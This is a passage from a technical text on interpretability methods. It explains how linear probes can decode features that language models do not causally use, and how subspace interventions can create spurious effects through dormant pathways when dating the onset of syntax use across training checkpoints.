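A probe may also find a direction that the model doesn't use but that correlates with one it does. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied very small transformers that learned to close brackets in the right order, as in "([{}])". Probes could decode how deeply each bracket was nested, but erasing the probe's direction for depth had almost no effect on the models' accuracy. On the harder versions of the task, blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random attention link.

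They found similar results on an artificial agreement task with up to three attractors. Blocking the single attention link to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs. But when Sharma and colleagues edited the models' attention queries and keys, they found that the decoded directions for depth and distance did help determine where the models attended. The effect depended on where they made the edit as well as which direction they edited.

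An edit may affect only a later prediction. The number of "keys" does not help predict the next word, "to", but it does help predict the verb several words later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) distinguishes a feature's direct influence on the next token from its "pre-cached" influence on later ones, and shows how to estimate their ratio by intervention. For agreement, researchers should therefore measure the effect at the verb, wherever they make the edit.

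Averaging can hide an effect. If a researcher adds the plural direction to every sentence and scores the correct verb, the score at the late checkpoint of the worked model rises by 3 for plural subjects and falls by 3 for singular ones. The average change is zero, even though the model depends entirely on $z$.

### When the method creates the effect

An edit can also make a network do something it never does by itself. In a simplified case based on *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a network has three hidden values, (−1, 0, −1) for a singular subject and (1, 0, 1) for a plural one. The output is twice the second value plus the third. Since the second value is always 0, only the third affects the output in practice.

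If the researcher now swaps along the direction that combines the first two values equally, the singular state becomes (0, 1, −1). The output changes from −1 to 1, just as it would if the researcher had swapped the third value. This happens because the swap carries the difference in the unused first value over to the second, which is normally inactive but has a strong connection to the output. A researcher would conclude that the network stores number in the first two values and uses it from there.

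Swapping the first two values in full exposes the mistake, because the second value is 0 in both sentences and so the output does not change. The paper also recommends repeating the swap with only the part of the direction that is connected to the output. Here that part is the second value, so this swap would have no effect either.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from a real language model in which swapping along one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's whole output changed it by only 8%. Limiting the size of an edit doesn't prevent this mismatch, because a swap along one direction is never larger than the difference between the two complete states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) covers the wider problem of edits that push hidden states away from those the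 network normally produces. Such an edit is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but its results are misleading if it activates a dormant pathway.

According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. That may be true when the goal is to control a model. But such effects are a serious problem for determining when a model starts to use syntax, because they show what the network could be made to do rather than what it does with ordinary sentences.

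This matters most at early checkpoints. Arora and colleagues found that DAS produced an effect in Pythia-1B even before training, when the model had learned no grammar. A search can probably find some direction that links the input to the output even in a random network. Without a step-0 baseline and a control with arbitrary words at every checkpoint, researchers using DAS could date the start of syntax use far too early.

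### Setting the tests side by side

For agreement, researchers could make three changes to the same sentences at every checkpoint. The first replaces "key" with "keys" in the prompt, the second swaps the whole hidden state at one position, and the third swaps only the chosen direction there. Suppose the average shifts in log odds are:

| Step | Probe accuracy | Changing the noun | Swapping the whole state | Swapping the direction |
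|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 512 | 95% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 98% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

At steps 0 and 512, the direction has a much larger effect than the complete state that contains it, so most of that effect comes from the method. By step 2,000, changing the noun matters, most of its influence passes through this position, and the direction accounts for nearly all of that portion. The model therefore started to use the noun's number in this form between steps 512 and 2,000, even though the direction's effect was already large at step 512 and barely changed over that interval.

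The noun's remaining influence probably takes another route, which the researcher can look for by repeating the swaps at other positions and layers. The onset of use should be determined by the same rule as the probe's onset. Otherwise, part of the measured lag would come from the difference between the rules.
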